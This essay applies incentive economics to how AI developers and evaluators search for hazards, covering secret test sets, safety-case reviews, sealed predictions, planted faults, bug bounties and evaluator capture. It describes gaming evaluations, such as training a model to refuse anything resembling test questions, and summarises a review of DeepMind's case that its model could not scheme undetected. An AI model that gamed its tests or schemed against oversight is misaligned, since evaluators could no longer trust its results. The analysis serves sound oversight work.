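If a test covers only part of what matters, people have a reason to neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides attention among several tasks, not all of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores in basic skills. The teacher gains by spending less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. When two tasks compete for the same attention and the unmeasured one is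 essential, the employer can do best by paying a fixed wage, assuming that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

A laboratory that tests only for lead acts like a bonus for finding lead, and any hours the toy maker spends on hinges are hours it can't spend on lead. A regulator can hardly copy the fixed wage, because a test result that changed nothing would be pointless. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to someone else, is more useful. The toy maker could have one team prepare for the laboratory's tests and pay another a fixed wage to look for all other hazards, although it would still need a reason to fund the second team.

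Air pollution data show how people respond to an announced test. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to study places where official US monitors ran one day in six, on a published schedule. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit. The study found no gap around monitors that ran every day.

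### Drawing the test from a secret set

An evaluator could instead leave the developer unsure what it will test. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator that wants an AI developer to train its model for every task that matters to society. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer may know others, but it cares only about its published score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests, the developer gains from other work only when that work also raises its scores on the list. Truong and colleagues prove that no way of scoring such a list can guarantee the best result for society.

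They propose instead drawing one task at random from a set the evaluator keeps secret. The developer then prepares for every task it thinks the set might contain, giving more weight to those it considers more likely. The tasks it prepares for can include some the evaluator has never thought of.

Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4B·TV(µ, π̃).

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. µ is the importance of each task to society, and π̃ is the weight the developer's beliefs give that task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight that would have to move between tasks to make π̃ match µ. If the developer expects the test to reflect what matters to society, TV is zero and society loses nothing.

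Suppose the toy maker has to prepare for three equally important risks: lead, small parts and battery compartments. Its score on each is 100 times the square root of the share of its safety budget spent on that risk, so the first dollars help most. The laboratory can test only for lead and small parts.

| What the firm expects | Budget for lead, small parts and batteries | Scores | Average score |
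|---|---|---|---|
| A published test of lead and small parts | 50%, 50%, 0% | 71, 71, 0 | 47 |
| A secret draw, with chances of 40%, 40% and 20% | 44%, 44%, 11% | 67, 67, 33 | 56 |
| A secret draw, with equal chances | 33%, 33%, 33% | 58, 58, 58 | 58 |

In the second row, about 13% of the weight would have to move to batteries to match society's priorities, so TV is about 0.13. B is 100 points, so the formula allows a loss of up to 53 points, but the actual loss is about 2. A tighter proof would halve the limit, but the limit would still be a poor forecast of the loss.

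The laboratory cannot test batteries. It gets the firm to work on them only because the firm overestimates what the laboratory can test, and repeated tests correct this mistake. Suppose the firm's initial beliefs carry the weight of ten past draws: four of lead, four of small parts and two of batteries. After ten real draws, five of lead and five of small parts, the firm puts the chance of a battery test at 10% and cuts batteries' share of its budget from 11% to about 2%.

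Real tests leak in similar ways. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American students did better on the skills that earlier state tests had covered most often. Scores can also give away information even when the questions stay secret. By 2024, developers had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks of ARC, a test of AI reasoning, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's interface also shows the developer its questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes sending the questions and the model to encrypted hardware, so neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other.

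In Truong and colleagues' model, the developer learns which subjects the evaluator covers, so new questions about the same subjects don't solve the problem. The evaluator has to find and fill the gaps in its coverage, for example by studying incident reports and users' complaints. In simulations based on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never did this. If it shifted a tenth or a fifth of the test's weight towards gaps each round, the loss grew at first and then shrank.

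The evaluator must also decide how many tasks to use in each round. More tasks make the score more reliable but reveal more. If there are N possible tasks, ρ is the share of weight renewed each round and σ is the spread of scores, Truong and colleagues recommend

k = σρN/(√(ρN) − σ)

tasks per round. With 400 possible tasks, a tenth of the weight renewed and a spread of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is three or four. Evaluators may renew their tests much more slowly than this. HELM, a well-known set of AI tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

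### When secrecy backfires

Secrecy about what the evaluation will test can leave the developer with no reason to search at all. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with speed traps. When police are few, announcing where they are at least stops speeding on those roads, but secrecy makes drivers slow down everywhere if police are plentiful or fines are high.

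Suppose each of the toy maker's three searches costs $20,000, skipping a search means failing the matching test, and the laboratory has time for only one test. If failing costs $30,000 and the laboratory announces that it will test for lead, the firm searches only for lead. If the laboratory instead picks the test at random and keeps it secret, skipping any one search has an expected cost of only $10,000, so the firm skips all three. The secret test would lead the firm to do all three searches if failing cost $90,000. This is discouraging for secret tests of AI models, because Casper and colleagues found no documented fix for most of the serious problems that outsiders reported, which suggests that the penalty for failing may be too small.

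Secrecy may also fail to spread effort evenly. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), an employer keeps secret which of two tasks will earn more. This balances the employee's effort only if the employee dislikes risk enough. The toy maker spread its budget because the first dollars spent on each risk helped most. If every dollar helped equally, then in the table's second row a firm that cared only about its average score would spend nothing on batteries. A firm that feared a blocked launch would be more inclined to cover every risk.

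In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave et al., 2026), Truong and some of the same colleagues also simulated a market with six AI companies. Private tests brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but moved them further from it on the other three. The private version of a medical test, for instance, gave more credit for general reasoning, which the companies had already trained heavily. The simulation leaves out the companies' internal safety tests, so it provides evidence about how well scores reflect customers' satisfaction, but not about the companies' own search for hazards.

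### From training to searching

Truong and colleagues' argument applies fairly well to searching if the developer can fix what it finds before the test. A developer that doesn't know which of several risks the laboratory will check then has a reason to search for all of them.

But the developer in their model cares only about its score. The toy maker also loses D if nobody finds a hazard, and it relies on the laboratory to prevent some of those losses. A secret draw could make the toy maker divide its search more sensibly without making it search more overall. Their model also has no equivalent of G, so it doesn't cover a firm that would rather not know about a hazard.

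A developer can also pass a test without finding anything. It might train a model to refuse every request that resembles a test question, and never learn whether the dangerous knowledge is easy to extract in some other way. Neither party can prepare for a hazard that neither has imagined. Secret tests therefore seem best at directing the search among known kinds of risk. An evaluator that wants to reward the search itself has to examine how the developer searched.

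### Reviewing the search instead of repeating it

The most direct way to reward the developer's own search is to grade the evidence it produces. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. If approval depends on a good safety case, a developer that has hardly searched for hazards has little evidence to submit.

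*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six reviewers found by working about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both an expert human's skill at avoiding detection and an awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that the model lacked them. The reviewers replied that severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone trying to hide anything. Rerunning DeepMind's tests would not have exposed this gap, because the problem was what DeepMind had chosen to test.

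METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have found similar gaps. In one, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but it pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed and suggested that more might remain undetected. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. A developer can use comments like these to decide where to search next, but the reviews can't show whether Anthropic then searched harder.

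A developer can do better in a review by improving the document instead of its search for hazards. The DeepMind reviewers warn against treating a safety case as paperwork. They also saw only the hazard analysis that DeepMind had published, so they couldn't tell whether it had done more. A company may also avoid review altogether. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

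One option is to count missing evidence against the developer. A podcast from Resources for the Future describes how the US Acid Rain Program does this for power plants. If a plant supplies too few pollution readings, the regulator fills each gap with the highest recent value, so the plant gains nothing by switching off its monitor. A reviewer could similarly treat every risk that the developer hasn't investigated as a serious hazard until the developer shows otherwise.

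### Predictions sealed before the test

Before an outside test, the developer could give a neutral party a dated, sealed list of the hazards it has found and those it expects the evaluator to find. After the test, it would pay a charge for each hazard the evaluator found that wasn't on the list. The charge raises F without raising G, like a fine that the developer avoids by finding and reporting the hazard itself.

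Existing proposals contain parts of this design. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders draw up their own list of ways a system could cause harm and then compare it with the developer's. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam for AI models in which developers submit a final version before seeing the questions. Developers then could not test many versions in private and report the best, as one company did with 27 versions on a popular ranking site. Dave and colleagues suggest simulating a regulator that records how much a company promises to spend on safety and later checks whether it kept the promise, with a penalty if it did not. They note that companies might promise too little.

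A developer could game a sealed list by putting every possible hazard on it. To discourage this, the evaluator could ask for the probability of each hazard and grade the answers as meteorologists grade weather forecasts. Requiring a test that demonstrates each hazard would exclude honest suspicions. Suppose the evaluator charges the developer $100,000 times the square of the forecast's error, which is the difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the laboratory finds the hazard and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that thinks the chance is 20% expects to pay $16,000 if it says so, $25,000 if it says 50% and $80,000 if it says 100%. It therefore does best to be honest, and would spend up to $16,000 to learn the answer beforehand.

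Sealed predictions have a serious weakness, because the firm forecasts what the laboratory will find, not what is wrong with the toy. A firm that knows the laboratory never tests hinges can forecast zero for weak hinges and pay nothing. Sealed predictions therefore work best with an evaluator whose methods the developer can't easily predict.

### Planting known faults

An evaluator can plant hazards to estimate what share a developer finds. Suppose it mixes 20 deliberately faulty toys into a batch that the firm's testers are about to inspect, and the testers find 12 of them. This suggests that they find about 60% of similar faults. If they also find nine real faults, the batch probably had about 15, so about six remain.

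The evaluator could then reward the search directly. In the toy maker's model, paying the careful firm $9,000 for finding every planted fault, and proportionately less for finding fewer, would raise its search from 56% to 80%. The payment is small compared with the harm from missed hazards, partly because the firm earns it by searching well even when the toy turns out to be safe.

Airport screeners are already tested with fake weapons planted in X-ray images. An AI developer's testers could similarly receive a stream of models, a few of which had been deliberately trained to behave dangerously. This would be expensive, and somebody would have to make sure that none of the planted models reached users.

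Testers can cheat by learning to recognise the planted faults or by getting a tip from a colleague. Even without cheating, the estimate may be poor. If testers find 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. In Littlewood and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the testers missed one planted fault that most code readers found. A firm's result could vary widely depending on which faults the evaluator chose.

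### Paying outsiders for what they find

Many software companies pay a bounty to outsiders who report faults. The bounty is part of F, because the company can avoid paying it by finding the fault first. But the bounty also attracts more outsiders, and the company may rely on them.

Suppose a $50,000 bounty raises the chance that an outsider finds a hazard from 30% to 50%, and F and G are otherwise zero. The share of hazards the careful firm finds falls from 56% to 47%, and the share that everyone misses falls only from 31% to 27%. If the bounty is $150,000 and outsiders still have a 50% chance, the firm finds 60%, as it did when working alone, and everyone together misses 20%. A small bounty may therefore bring in useful reports, as the programme studied in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* did, without much encouraging the developer's own search.

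A developer that writes its own bounty rules can exclude the most embarrassing hazards, offer too little to attract skilled people, or refuse to pay by claiming it already knew about a hazard. A sealed list of known hazards would expose that claim if it were false. Employees can also cheat by passing a hazard to a friend outside the company and sharing the bounty.

### Who pays the evaluator

All of these designs need an evaluator willing to report bad news, which is hard to ensure if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. The paper proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. AI companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending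 on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each for the largest. Evaluators would also rotate between companies after a set period.

A fund breaks the direct link between a company and its evaluator, but companies could still influence the fund by threatening to withdraw their contributions. A compulsory levy would reduce this risk. Rotation also has a drawback, since each new evaluator has to learn how the company works.

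The fund could assign evaluators at random and pay another team to repeat some of their work, as in the Gujarat trial. But only a few organisations can test frontier AI models, and a random draw could send a team without biologists to look for biological risks. Drawing only from teams qualified for each risk would avoid this, if there were enough of them. Repeating the work is also less reliable for unknown hazards than for chimney smoke, because two teams can miss the same hazard and agree that there is none. Planted faults could help, since they can test the evaluator as well as the developer.

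Another possibility is to pay the evaluator for each hazard it finds. This gives it the strengths and weaknesses of an advocate against release, and it may report trivial faults to earn more.

The evaluator could instead pay when a hazard that it missed later causes harm. In the toy example, one design in ten contains a hazard and the careful firm finds 56% of these hazards, so 4.4% of designs reach the evaluator with a hazard that the firm missed. If the evaluator owed $100,000 for each hazard that it also missed, raising its success rate from 30% to 40% would save it an average of just $440 a design. The payment would have to be much larger to make the evaluator search hard, perhaps more than a small research organisation could afford. For a true catastrophe, any realistic payment would be far smaller than the harm.

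It also matters who receives the money. If the evaluator compensates the firm, the firm's loss from a missed hazard drops from $300,000 to $200,000, and its own search falls from 56% to 37%. If the money goes into a public fund, the firm's loss and its incentive to search stay the same. An evaluator that promises to reimburse its client may therefore search harder itself but lead the client to search less.

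### How a captured evaluator weakens both searches

An evaluator is captured when it serves the developer's interests instead of the public's. A captured evaluator has little reason to search for hazards, because it gains nothing by finding one it won't report and might lose a client by reporting honestly.

In the toy maker's model, a careful firm that knows the evaluator will report no hazards, and gets no benefit from its approval, searches exactly as it would alone. Capture weakens the firm's search when customers or courts still trust a clean report. If the report halves the firm's loss from a missed hazard, the firm finds 40% of hazards instead of 80%, and the other 60% reach the shops because nobody else is really looking.

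A careless firm searches mainly because it fears being caught, and a captured evaluator removes that fear. The careless firm described earlier would search no harder than it would with no evaluator, so 90% of its hazards would reach the shops, compared with 55% under an honest 30% laboratory.
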